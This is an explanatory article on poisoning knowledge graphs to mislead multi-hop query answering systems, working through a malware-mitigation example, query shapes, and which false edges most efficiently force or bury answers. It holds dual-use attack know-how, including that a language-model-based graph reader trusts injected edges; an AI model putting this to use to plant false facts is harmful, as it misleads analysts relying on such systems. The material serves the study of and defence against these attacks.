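# Adversarial changes to knowledge graphs used for multi-hop and complex logical query answering

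## Knowledge graphs, logical queries and the systems that answer them

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network. Its nodes stand for entities, such as people, drugs or pieces of malware, and each link between two nodes records one statement about them. Wikidata and Freebase cover general knowledge, while other graphs cover a single field, such as the relations among genes, drugs and diseases. Computer systems use these graphs to answer questions, including questions with several conditions that take more than one fact to answer. Even large graphs lack many true facts, so these systems also guess missing links.

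Anyone who can add false facts to a knowledge graph, or remove true ones, can change the answers. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* that most research on such attacks has concerned systems that predict one missing fact at a time. Their attack, ROAR, targets questions that combine several facts. A longer chain of facts can break in more places, but a false answer must also satisfy each extra condition, so it isn't obvious in advance whether combining facts makes answers more or less fragile. It also isn't obvious where in the graph a changed fact does the most damage.

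### One question and its parts

Xi and colleagues use the example of a security analyst who asks how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks. BusyBox is a bundle of basic Unix tools that many routers and cameras run. A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack floods a victim with traffic from many machines at once. The malware in question is Mirai, and the remedy is to reset the device's credentials. Three statements in the graph support that answer:

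- BusyBox → target-by → Mirai
- DDoS → launch-by → Mirai
- Mirai → mitigate-by → credential-reset

Each statement is an edge, which the literature also calls a fact or a triple because it has three parts: a head entity (BusyBox), a relation (target-by) and a tail entity (Mirai). The question names two entities, BusyBox and DDoS. These are its anchors, from which answering starts. It doesn't name Mirai, which is an intermediate entity: something that has to exist for the question to have an answer, but that the analyst did not ask for. One step along one relation is a hop, and a chain of hops from an anchor is a branch. Here two branches of one hop each meet at the malware, and a further hop leads to the remedy. In logical notation the question asks for every A such that, for some M,

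target-by(BusyBox, M) ∧ launch-by(DDoS, M) ∧ mitigate-by(M, A).

Two operations on sets of entities are enough to answer it exactly. Projection takes a set and a relation and returns every entity that the relation links to a member of the set. Intersection returns the entities that several sets share. Suppose the graph also contains Brickerbot, malware that targets BusyBox like Mirai but permanently disables devices (a PDoS attack). Projection from BusyBox gives Mirai and Brickerbot, projection from DDoS gives Mirai, and the intersection is Mirai alone. Projection from Mirai along mitigate-by then gives credential-reset.

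The arrangement of hops and operators is the query shape. Researchers write it with a p for projection, an i for intersection and a u for union:

| Shape | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | one hop | Which malware targets BusyBox? |
| 2p | chain of two hops | What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox? |
| 3p | chain of three hops | What other malware do those same remedies stop? |
| 2i, 3i | two or three branches that meet at the answer | Which malware targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks? |
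| ip | branches meet, then one more hop | What mitigates the malware that does both? |
| pi | a two-hop branch and a one-hop branch meet at the answer | Which remedies work on malware that targets BusyBox and also on Brickerbot? |
| 2u | either branch will do | Which malware targets BusyBox or launches DDoS attacks? |

The analyst's question is an ip query, and so is the standard example in *Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020), which is to find where Canadian citizens with a Turing Award graduated. Benchmarks also include query shapes with negation, as in a search for malware that targets BusyBox and does not launch DDoS attacks.

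### Missing edges

Exact matching works only if all three edges are present. If the edge from DDoS to Mirai is missing, the intersection is empty and the analyst gets no answer, even though the other two edges remain. Such gaps are normal, because new malware appears all the time and a cyber-threat graph depends on somebody having analysed it, written a report and fed the report into the graph. The field therefore works under the open-world assumption, which holds that a statement absent from the graph may still be true. *Exploring the Paradigm Shift from Grounding to Skolemization for Complex Query Answering* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption formally.

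Link prediction handles the simplest version of the problem, a single missing edge. The system gives each entity an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until the edges in the graph score high and made-up edges score low. Entities with similar edges tend to get similar embeddings. If the graph links DDoS to a second strain of malware that shares most of Mirai's edges, the missing link from DDoS to Mirai will probably score well too. The system can then rank all entities by how well they complete "DDoS, launch-by, ?".

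Predicting every missing link in advance and then running exact matching on the completed graph takes too much computation. Matching time can grow exponentially with the size of the query, and the added links make the graph denser, which slows matching further, as Ren and colleagues observe. Practical systems use other approaches, which fall roughly into three families.

### Queries as vectors, boxes and distributions

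The first family turns the whole question into a position in the same space as the entities and returns whatever lies nearest. Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs*, introduced the idea with a system named GQE, for graph query embedding. Each entity is a vector. For the analyst's question, GQE goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the BusyBox vector by a matrix that it has learned for target-by, and the DDoS vector by the matrix for launch-by. Each result stands for a set of malware.
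2. It passes both vectors through a small neural network, takes an average or a minimum coordinate by coordinate, and multiplies by another learned matrix. This plays the part of intersection.
3. It multiplies the result by the matrix for mitigate-by.
4. It ranks all entities by the angle between their vectors and the final one.

The number of operations grows only linearly with the number of edges in the query. GQE does not look up edges or select Mirai as an intermediate answer, because training on sample questions and answers has already encoded the edges in its vectors and matrices.

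A single point represents a set poorly, though, so Ren and colleagues replaced it with a box. An anchor is a box of size zero. Projection shifts the centre and enlarges the box, while intersection takes a weighted average of the centres and makes the new box smaller than the smallest input box. In a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, BusyBox is at 2, and target-by adds 3 to the centre and 1 to the half-width, giving a box from 4 to 6. DDoS is at 9, and launch-by subtracts 3.5 from the centre and adds 1 to the half-width, giving a box from 4.5 to 6.5. With equal weights and a shrinking factor of 0.7, the intersection runs from 4.55 to 5.95. It contains Mirai at 5.2 but not Brickerbot at 4.2, which was inside the BusyBox box. If mitigate-by adds 7 to the centre and 0.5 to the half-width, the final box runs from 11.05 to 13.45, and credential-reset at 12.5 counts as an answer. In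 the real system the boxes have hundreds of dimensions, and distance inside the box counts for less than distance outside it.

BetaE, also from 2020, replaces the box with beta distributions, curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. According to Lu and colleagues, it computes projection with a neural network and intersection with a weighted combination of these numbers, then ranks answers by how far their distributions diverge from the query's. BetaE adds support for negation by taking the reciprocal of both numbers, which turns a peak into a trough, so it can also handle the question about malware that does not launch DDoS attacks.

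All three compress the graph heavily. Hamilton and colleagues proved that GQE can reproduce exact answers if its vectors have about as many coordinates as the graph has entities. In practice the vectors are far shorter. Xi and colleagues used 300 dimensions by default, and their threat graph has 178,000 entities. The compression loses some true edges. *Neural, Symbolic and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs*, a 2020 survey, makes this criticism of GQE and Query2Box, noting that both can fail to return answers that follow logically from edges already in the graph.

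### Scoring one link at a time

The second family of methods handles each link of the question separately. *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQD, which scores each link with an ordinary link predictor trained only on single edges. For the analyst's question, CQD scores entities as completions of the BusyBox link and the DDoS link and keeps the k with the highest scores, presumably including Mirai. For each of these, it scores the possible remedies and again keeps the best k, which leaves at most k × k combinations. It then merges the link scores of each combination into one score, using a simple rule such as the minimum or the product, and picks the combination with the highest score.

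Unlike GQE, CQD identifies specific intermediate entities, so an analyst can see that the advice to reset credentials came through Mirai. It also needs far less training data. However, its link predictor was not trained to make scores comparable across relations, so a relation with generally low scores can determine the outcome by itself. Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2023) added a small learned rescaling to correct this in *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering*. CQD's search also keeps only the top k candidates, so it permanently loses any correct intermediate entity that ranks lower. Systems that check every candidate, such as QTO and FIT, avoid this, but their computation grows exponentially along a chain of unknowns.

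### Reading the edges that exist

Neither GQE nor CQD, as described so far, consults the graph when answering a question, even when it contains the needed edges. A hybrid system reads existing links from the graph and predicts the missing ones. The simplest design gives every existing link the top score of 1 and uses the predictor to score the rest. If all three edges are present, the combination BusyBox, DDoS, Mirai, credential-reset gets a perfect total. If the DDoS edge is missing, the hybrid reads the other two links and predicts that one.

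*ROG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read the graph. A program splits the question into single-operation steps, fetches a limited set of nearby edges for each step, and gives them to the model as text. The model lists the entities that satisfy the step, and the program stores the list for the next one.

Two other recent methods extend the older families. Lu and colleagues keep query embeddings but add explicit logical constraints to the training, and their method needs much less computation to answer a query than exhaustive link scoring does. *Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries* (Fei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies link scoring to questions with several unknowns at once, such as pairs of accounts in a suspected fraud.

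### Two routes for a false edge

If an attacker gets the false edge "BusyBox, target-by, X" into the graph, where X is a harmless or unrelated program, the effect depends on the system.

In GQE, Query2Box or CQD, an injected edge has no effect until the embeddings are retrained. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, therefore assume that the attacker acts before training. The injected edge is then one training example among many, and it shifts the embeddings of BusyBox and X towards values that give the edge a high score. Other edges of BusyBox pull its embedding the other way, so the net shift may be small. But every query about BusyBox uses that embedding, including queries unrelated to X, and deleting the false edge does not restore it until the model is trained again.

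A hybrid is open to the second route. It reads the false edge at answer time and gives it the same full score as a true one, with no retraining and no dilution. The effect is narrower, since only questions that step along that edge meet it. In the system of Zhang and colleagues the edge also has to be among those the program fetches, and the program favours edges whose relation appears in the question. One detail of their design probably helps an attacker: it replaces all names with neutral identifiers, to keep the language model from answering out of memory. A model that sees only identifiers can't notice that a claim about BusyBox is absurd. (They did not test attacks.)

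A hybrid that also retrains its link predictor on the altered graph is vulnerable through both the edges it looks up and the links it predicts. When a true edge is removed, a hybrid has to predict a link it would otherwise have treated as certain, and an embedding model loses a training example that helped constrain its embeddings.

### Two measures

All these systems return a ranked list, so researchers measure how high the right answer ranks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is one divided by the rank of the right answer, averaged over all questions. Hits@5 is the share of questions with a right answer among the top five. If the right answers to four questions rank 1, 2, 4 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 4, or about 0.46, and Hits@5 is 0.75.

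MRR and Hits@5 respond to different damage. If an attack pushes the first answer from rank 1 to rank 2, MRR falls to 0.34 and Hits@5 doesn't change. If it pushes the third answer from rank 4 to rank 6, MRR hardly changes (0.44) but Hits@5 drops to 0.5. The first case matters more to an analyst who acts on the top suggestion.

Benchmarks test guessing by hiding part of the graph. Fei and colleagues count 272,115 training edges in FB15k-237, a widely used extract from Freebase, and about 38,000 more held back for validation and testing. They call an answer hard if it depends on a held-back edge. Scores are often well below 1 even without an attack. For ip queries on FB15k, an older and larger extract, Zhang and colleagues report an MRR of 0.42 for GQE, 0.47 for Query2Box, 0.54 for CQD and 0.62 for their own system.

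### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Attackers on these systems have one of two aims. In a forced-answer attack, the attacker picks an answer in advance and wants the system to return it for every question that contains a certain target pattern. Xi and colleagues give the pattern "BusyBox, target-by, some malware, mitigate-by, ?" with credential-reset as the forced answer. That is the right advice for Mirai but useless for Brickerbot, where an analyst who follows it leaves the device exposed. In a degradation attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In both cases, the attacker wants the answers to all other questions to stay the same, because a system that suddenly fails everywhere is likely to be inspected.

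For a forced-answer attack, researchers compute MRR and Hits@5 for the attacker's chosen answer, so a high value means the attack succeeded. For a degradation attack, they compute the same measures for the true answer and report how much they drop.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Some may have the complete graph, while others have only the public sources behind it, from which they can build a partial copy, called a surrogate graph, to plan the attack. They may know the exact model, only that it uses boxes rather than vectors, or nothing about it. They also may or may not know which questions were used for training and which ones users will ask. The 2021 ROAR paper combines three kinds of access (to the graph, to the query, or to both) with knowledge or ignorance of each of the model's two components, the entity embeddings and the operators, which gives twelve attacks.

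An attacker may add edges, remove edges or influence the query. Adding edges is the most realistic option for an outsider, because threat graphs take in reports from open sources quickly and with little checking, and even curated medical graphs rely on third-party data. Removing edges usually requires access to the graph, which attacks on link prediction often assume and ROAR does not. A budget limits the number of edges the attacker can add or remove.

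An attacker can influence the question without access to the graph. For example, Brickerbot's developer could make it also launch DDoS attacks, solely to mislead analysts. An analyst who examines an infected router would then report both signs and ask exactly the question in the running example. Using an unaltered graph, the system identifies Mirai and recommends a credential reset, which correctly answers the analyst's question but doesn't help against Brickerbot.

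The ROAR papers are easy to misread because the meaning of "targeted" changes between them. In 2021, Xi and colleagues used "targeted" for an attack that forces a chosen answer and "untargeted" for one that causes any error. In 2023, Xi and colleagues called the forced-answer attack a "backdoor" attack and used "targeted" for one that causes any error on the chosen questions. The 2023 paper isn't fully consistent either, since its list of contributions keeps the 2021 wording, "targeted and untargeted attacks".

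## A small worked graph: what one false edge does to an exact answer

Exact matching uses only the edges in the graph, so we can work out by hand how one changed edge affects its answers. The graph below extends the BusyBox example to twelve entities: three products (BusyBox, a camera and a router), two kinds of attack, four pieces of malware and three remedies. The two worms and most of the new edges are fictional.

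| Relation | Edges |
|---|---|
| target-by | BusyBox → Mirai, BusyBox → Brickerbot, camera → Mirai, camera → Worm-1, router → Worm-1, router → Worm-2 |
| launch-by | DDoS → Mirai, DDoS → Worm-1, PDoS → Brickerbot |
| mitigate-by | Mirai → credential-reset, Brickerbot → firmware-restore, Worm-1 → credential-reset, Worm-1 → patch, Worm-2 → credential-reset |

Suppose an attacker adds the false edge "Brickerbot, mitigate-by, credential-reset". Or suppose, starting again from the original graph, someone removes the true edge "Mirai, mitigate-by, credential-reset". The answers change as follows:

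| Question | Original answers | With the false edge | Without the true edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mitigates Brickerbot? (1p) | firmware-restore | firmware-restore, credential-reset | no change |
| What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox? (2p) | credential-reset, firmware-restore | no change | firmware-restore |
| What mitigates malware that targets the camera? (2p) | credential-reset, patch | no change | no change |
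| What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks? (ip) | credential-reset | no change | none |
| What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox and launches PDoS attacks? (ip) | firmware-restore | firmware-restore, credential-reset | no change |
| Which remedies work on malware that targets BusyBox and also on Brickerbot? (pi) | firmware-restore | firmware-restore, credential-reset | no change |
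| Which remedies work on malware that targets BusyBox but not on Brickerbot? (negation) | credential-reset | none | none |

### Why additions only add, and how negation changes that

Except in the last row, the false edge never removes an answer and the deletion never adds one. This is because each answer depends on a set of edges that together fit the question. Such a set is a minimal support if it contains no unnecessary edges. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) proves that an answer remains after deletions exactly when at least one of its minimal supports is intact. For the camera question, credential-reset has one support through Mirai and another through Worm-1, so it remains an answer when the Mirai edge is deleted. Adding an edge leaves every existing support in place.

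Database researchers call a question monotone if adding facts can never make a true answer false. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) list chains of hops, intersections and unions among the monotone questions, which covers every standard query shape without negation. An attacker who can only add edges therefore can't make exact matching drop a right answer to such a question, and can only add wrong ones. The analyst who asks about PDoS malware on BusyBox still sees firmware-restore, but now has to choose between it and a useless password reset. Neural systems that rank answers don't have this guarantee, because a false edge can push the right answer down the list.

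Negation removes the guarantee for exact matching too. In the last row of the table, the attacker adds an edge and the only right answer disappears, because credential-reset now appears to work on Brickerbot as well. Deleting an edge can also add answers. "Which malware targets BusyBox and does not launch DDoS attacks?" returns only Brickerbot at first, but returns Mirai too once the edge from DDoS to Mirai is deleted. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (Reshef, Kimelfeld and Livshits, 2020) gives the example of a search for farmers who export a product to a country where it doesn't grow. A false record that the product grows there can only turn a yes into a no. If the same relation appears both with and without negation, as mitigate-by does in the last row, an added edge may create or remove answers, depending on which part of the question it matches.

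### Counting the damage along a chain

The table covers a few questions, but one false edge can affect every question that steps along it. For a chain, there is a simple upper limit. Let the false edge run from u to v and serve as hop i. Any new wrong answer must come from a route that uses this edge, because otherwise it would have been an answer already. So the anchor must reach u by the first i − 1 hops, and the answer must be reachable from v by the remaining hops. This gives

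new wrong anchor-answer pairs ≤ (anchors that reach u) × (answers reachable from v).

The left factor is 1 at the first hop because u is the anchor, and the right factor is 1 at the last hop because v is the answer.

If the question "What mitigates malware that targets X?" is asked for all three products, a false edge from Worm-1 to firmware-restore creates two wrong pairs, one for the camera and one for the router. A false edge from BusyBox to Worm-1 adds only patch, because Worm-1's other remedy, credential-reset, was already an answer for BusyBox. Because answers can overlap like this, multiplying gives an upper limit on the number of new wrong pairs, not an exact count.

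Tao, He and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Local Sensitivities of Counting Queries with Joins*, use the same product to measure how strongly a database count depends on one record, mainly in order to protect privacy. In their example, a link with two routes leading into it and two leading out changes the count by four. They count routes and not distinct pairs of endpoints, so for them the product is exact. They also give an algorithm that finds the most influential possible record for a chain in polynomial time, including records not yet in the database. An attacker with a full copy of the graph could use it to find the false edge that creates the most routes. (Both the formula and the algorithm assume that no relation occurs twice in the chain. If one does, the false edge may serve at several hops, and the limit becomes the sum of the products for each hop, counted on the altered graph.)

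A large product can still mean little damage for any single user. Suppose 200 anchors reach u and 5 answers are reachable from v. The false edge then creates up to 1,000 wrong pairs, spread over 200 questions with 5 wrong answers each. A false edge that starts at a single anchor and leads to an entity with 40 answers beyond it creates only 40 wrong pairs, but all in one question. If each question originally had 5 right answers, half of the returned answers are right in the first case and only one in nine in the second.

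The left factor is therefore the number of questions affected, and the right factor is the damage to each. Edges late in a chain tend to affect more questions, and edges early in a chain tend to do more damage to each, although this depends on how many edges the entities have. An attacker who wants to force a chosen answer would naturally add a last-hop edge to that answer from an entity that many anchors reach. This adds one wrong answer to each question, which is enough for the attack. An attacker who wants to bury the right answer to one question would instead link its anchor to an entity with many edges. In both cases, only the questions people actually ask matter, so affecting 200 anchors may be less useful to an attacker than affecting one popular anchor.

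### Intersections and the edges after them

An intersection adds a check that a chain doesn't have. In the analyst's question, the malware must both target BusyBox and launch DDoS attacks. A false edge from BusyBox to Worm-2 doesn't change the answer, because Worm-2 has no edge from DDoS. A false edge from BusyBox to Worm-1 adds patch to the answer, alongside credential-reset, because Worm-1 already satisfies the DDoS branch.

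This check works well against random errors. Say a graph lists 1,000 pieces of malware, of which 50 launch DDoS attacks. If an extraction error links BusyBox to one of the 1,000 at random, the error passes the DDoS branch one time in 20. If a third branch also admits 5% of the malware, independently of the DDoS branch, the error passes both branches one time in 400.

Instead of picking malware at random, an attacker can look up which malware launches DDoS attacks, which is probably public knowledge, and link BusyBox to one of those programs. Tao and colleagues narrow their search in a similar way. They consider only new records whose values already appear in the other relations they have to match, since no other record can change the result. This choice may also make the false claim more believable, because a report that a known DDoS worm has started to target BusyBox is less surprising than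 one about an unrelated program. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer is more constrained, because that answer needs one false edge for every branch it fails. For example, Worm-2 fails both branches of "Which malware targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks?", so the attacker has to add two false edges to make it an answer.

This does not apply to an edge after the intersection. In the PDoS question, Brickerbot correctly passes both branches because it targets BusyBox and launches PDoS attacks. The false edge from Brickerbot to credential-reset is followed only after that, and nothing in the question tests it. Whether a false edge is checked depends on its position in the question, not in the graph. In a pi question, the same relation can be on a branch before the intersection, where the other branch checks the result.

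A false edge after the intersection also affects more questions than one before it. If 200 products and 3 kinds of attack lead to the same malware, a false remedy for that malware can appear in the answers to 200 × 3 = 600 different ip questions. A false edge from one more product to that malware affects at most 3, one for each kind of attack.

### Random errors and chosen ones

If errors are independent, a graph's overall error rate can be used to estimate the risk to multi-hop answers. When 2% of edges are false, all three edges behind the analyst's answer are true with probability 0.98³, or 94.1%. Under this assumption, the chance that a derivation contains at least one false edge rises with its length, from 2% for one edge to 5.9% for three and 9.6% for five.

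Even for accidental errors, the figure is rough. It assumes that false edges fit into derivations as readily as true ones, but an intersection filters out most random errors. An answer with two separate three-edge derivations is also much safer than an answer with one, because if errors are independent, both derivations contain an error only 0.35% of the time. The second derivation adds less protection if one careless source supplied both.

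This calculation does not work for attacks, because the attacker chooses where the false edge goes. One false edge in a graph of a million is an error rate of 0.0001%, and the formula would put the risk to a three-edge derivation at about 0.0003%. But if that edge is a false remedy for Brickerbot, the wrong answer turns up every time someone asks how to deal with Brickerbot. An attacker who can add three edges can also build an entire false derivation on purpose, which random errors at a 2% rate would produce only about 8 times in a million. An audit that finds a low error rate in a random sample therefore gives little information about whether an attack on a particular question has succeeded.

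### Resilience: the fewest deletions that remove an answer

The simplest of several measures in database theory of how much an answer depends on particular facts is resilience, the smallest number of facts one must delete to remove the answer. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term for yes-or-no questions and showed how to apply it to a single answer by fixing the anchor and the answer in advance. In the small graph, credential-reset has resilience 1 as the answer to the analyst's question, because deleting any one of its three edges removes it. As a remedy for malware that targets the router, it has resilience 2, because one route runs through Worm-1 and another through Worm-2.

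For simple chains, resilience is a minimum cut, the smallest number of edges whose deletion disconnects the anchor from the answer. Standard algorithms compute this number quickly, and it equals the largest number of routes that share no edge. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* gives the example of a graph with edges s → a, a → t, s → b, b → t and a → b. Three routes lead from s to t, but deleting two edges, such as s → a and b → t, breaks them all.

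The same reasoning shows how many edge changes an attack needs for each query shape. The last column of the next table assumes that the rest of the query already has matches, so the attacker only needs to attach the wrong answer.

| Shape | Fewest deletions that remove an answer | Fewest false edges that add a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | 1 | 1 |
| 2p, 3p | as many as there are routes that share no edge | 1 |
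| 2i, 3i | 1 | one for each branch it fails, up to 2 or 3 |
| ip | one for each intermediate entity that leads to the answer | 1 |
| pi | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2u | 1, or 2 if both branches give the answer | 1 |

The effect of false edges on exact answers depends on how a question combines its links. An extra hop doesn't increase the number of false edges an attacker needs to add a wrong answer, but it gives the attacker more places to put one. An extra branch that meets at the answer does increase that number, but it also means that deleting one edge is enough to lose a right answer. The ip shape gets little protection from its two branches because the last hop comes after them.

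Resilience is harder to compute for some questions outside this table. For questions that use each relation once, Freire and colleagues proved that the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm handles every large case efficiently. The simplest hard case asks for three entities linked in a ring by three different relations. *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for questions about paths of limited length, resilience is NP-hard if any path left after discarding redundant alternatives uses the same relation twice. One deletion can then break a route at two hops, which the picture of pipes doesn't capture. This result concerns questions that ask whether such a path exists anywhere, so it doesn't settle the case of a fixed anchor and answer.

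### Responsibility and the Shapley value: how much one edge matters

Resilience describes an answer but doesn't identify which of the edges behind it matters most. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) adapted a measure of responsibility from the philosophy of causation. An edge's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other edges one must delete so that the answer still holds but would fail if this edge were deleted too. An edge the answer already depends on scores 1, and an edge that requires one prior deletion scores 1/2.

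On the small graph, the pi question "Which remedies work on malware that targets the router and also on Mirai?" shows the difference. The only answer is credential-reset. Five edges support it: two on the route through Worm-1, two on the route through Worm-2, and the edge from Mirai to credential-reset, which is required whichever route is used. The Mirai edge has responsibility 1. Each of the other four has responsibility 1/2, because the answer depends on it only after the other route has lost an edge.

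The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, treat facts as the players and the answer as the prize. One adds the facts in random order, and the Shapley value of a fact is the probability that its arrival makes the answer appear. (This reading holds for questions without negation.) For the Mirai edge in the pi question, the calculation goes as follows:

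1. The edge is equally likely to arrive first, second, third, fourth or fifth.
2. If it arrives first or second, no complete route is in place yet, so it can't complete the answer.
3. If it arrives third, the two earlier edges form a complete route in 2 of the 6 possible pairs.
4. If it arrives fourth or fifth, at least one complete route is always in place.

The value is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1 + 1)/5 = 7/15, or about 0.47. The other four edges share the remaining 8/15 equally, so each has 2/15, or about 0.13.

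Edges with the same responsibility can have different Shapley values, because only the Shapley value depends on how many other facts an edge needs to complete its route. Livshits and colleagues work through a graph in which three separate routes connect a to b, one with a single edge, one with two and one with three. The single edge has a Shapley value of 35/60, each edge on the two-edge route has 8/60, and each edge on the longest route has 3/60. All six have a responsibility of 1/3, because in every case one has to cut the two other routes before removing the edge disconnects a from b.

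When a query includes negation, Shapley values can also be negative. Reshef and colleagues ask whether some student who isn't a teaching assistant has registered for a course. The fact that Adam is an assistant has a value of −3/28, and the same fact about Ben has a value of −2/35. Adam's value is larger in magnitude because he has registered for two courses and Ben for one.

One can apply these measures to an injected edge by computing them for the wrong answer on the altered graph. In the PDoS question, the wrong answer has a single support of three edges, so the false edge has responsibility 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3. One can also ask in advance which missing facts would make something an answer. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) describes this as the counterpart for non-answers, with candidate missing facts in place of facts to delete.

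Exact Shapley values quickly become hard to compute. For questions without repeated relations, Livshits and colleagues proved that the calculation takes polynomial time if the question is hierarchical, meaning that for any two unnamed entities, the sets of conditions they occur in are nested or disjoint. Otherwise it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Once the anchor and the answer are fixed, a two-hop chain has only one unnamed entity and is easy, while a three-hop chain has two whose conditions partly overlap, which makes it hard. Khalil (2022), in *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries*, confirms that the boundary for path questions lies between two hops and three.

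These worst-case results probably offer little protection, because an attacker can use an estimate. The attacker can draw random orders of the edges and count how often a given edge completes the answer. For unions and intersections without negation, this gives a good approximation in polynomial time. Bienvenu and colleagues propose a measure that is easier to compute, which sums a weight over the minimal supports that contain the fact. In the pi question, with a weight of 1/3 for each three-edge support, the Mirai edge scores 2/3 and the others 1/3. For any fixed combination of unions and intersections, this measure takes polynomial time to compute exactly.

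Shapley values for different questions can be added together, which helps to locate the most important edges in a graph. For example, credential-reset is an answer to "What mitigates malware that targets X?" for BusyBox, the camera and the router. The edge from Mirai to credential-reset scores 1/2 for BusyBox and 1/4 for the camera, 3/4 in total. The corresponding edge from Worm-1 totals 1/2 and the one from Worm-2 totals 1/4. No edge from a product exceeds 1/2, since each serves only one of the three questions. If people asked about the router ten times as often as about each of the other two, the router's values would be multiplied by ten, and the edge from Worm-1 would have the highest total, 2.75.

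## Complex Query Decomposition: when a false edge wins under link scoring

A wrong answer does damage in a system that ranks its answers when it outscores the right one. Complex Query Decomposition (CQD) scores each link of a question separately, which makes it convenient for working out when this happens.

### How CQD scores an answer

CQD's link predictor is trained only on single edges. Arakelyan and colleagues count about 960,000 such training examples for FB15k. GQE and Query2Box also train on chains and intersections taken from the graph, for a total of 65 million examples.

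At answer time, CQD looks for the intermediate entities that give each candidate the highest total. For "What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox?", the score of a remedy A is

score(A) = max over M of T(s(BusyBox, target-by, M), s(M, mitigate-by, A)).

Here s is the predictor's score for one link, between 0 and 1, and M ranges over the possible malware. T is a t-norm, a function that extends the logical "and" from true and false to the numbers in between. CQD uses either the product of the scores or their minimum, whichever did better on held-out questions of the same shape. For a union it uses the counterpart of the t-norm, which for the product is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), so one high-scoring branch is enough to give the union a high score.

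A remedy's score is the maximum over its routes. Having five routes to credential-reset protects it against deletions but doesn't raise its score above that of the best route. A wrong answer therefore outranks the right one if just one of its routes scores higher than the right answer's best route.

### One false edge against a true path

This example uses illustrative scores and a made-up worm, Worm-3, which attacks printers and has a reinstall as its remedy. CQD scores the link from BusyBox to Mirai at 0.9 and the link from Mirai to credential-reset at 0.8. An attacker adds the false edge "BusyBox, target-by, Worm-3", and the link from Worm-3 to the reinstall scores 0.85. The outcome now depends on the false edge's score. A system that reads the edge from the graph and trusts it scores it 1, while a system that only learned the edge during training might score it 0.6.

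| Route | Link scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True path through Mirai | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| False edge read as certain | 1, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False edge learned at 0.6 | 0.6, 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.6 |

The reinstall wins under both the product and minimum rules if the system treats the false edge as certain, but under neither if the system has learned to score that edge at 0.6. For the reinstall to win, the false edge must score above 0.72/0.85, or about 0.85, under the product rule and above 0.8 under the minimum rule.

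Now suppose the analyst also asks for malware that launches DDoS attacks. Mirai scores 0.9 on this second branch and Worm-3 scores 0.05. The true answer gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. The false one gets 1 × 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.04, even though the false edge scores 1. If the minimum replaces the product, the scores are 0.8 and 0.05, and no further change to the BusyBox link can help the attacker, since only the lowest link score counts.

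The attacker has two ways around this. One is to add a second false edge, from DDoS to Worm-3, which would bring the reinstall's score back to 0.85 if the system also treats that edge as certain. The other is to choose different malware for the first edge. Exact matching requires malware that the graph already links to DDoS, but under link scoring the malware only has to look enough like malware that launches DDoS attacks to get a predicted score of about 0.77 on the second branch, which is enough to win under the product.

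A false edge at the last hop avoids the obstacle. If the attacker adds "Mirai, mitigate-by, reinstall", the false answer uses the same malware as the true one, so both have the same two branch scores and differ only in the last link. If the false edge is treated as certain, reinstall scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, against about 0.65 for credential-reset. Because the product multiplies both answers by the same branch scores, the remedy with the stronger last link always wins, however many branches come before it.

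When link scores are combined by taking their minimum, scores that aren't comparable across relations also affect where an attack is most effective. Arakelyan and colleagues' 2023 follow-up gives the example of a search for German music producers of a film, where the nationality scores are so low that they always determine the minimum. An attacker would then gain almost nothing from a false music-producer edge, whereas a false nationality edge would decide the answer. The learned rescaling would presumably restore some influence to music-producer edges, both true and false.

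### What the beam search discards

The formula takes the maximum over all malware, but CQD uses beam search, which keeps only the k best entities at the first hop before scoring the next link. Arakelyan and colleagues used held-out questions to choose k between 4 and 256.

*Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2022) tests CQD on answers that exact matching would find with certainty, because the graph contains every edge they need. On FB15k-237, CQD ranked such answers first only 45.7% of the time on average across nine query shapes, and 21.2% of the time for ip questions. The beam does not cause all of these errors, since CQD reached only 78.2% on single-link questions, which have no intermediate entities to drop.

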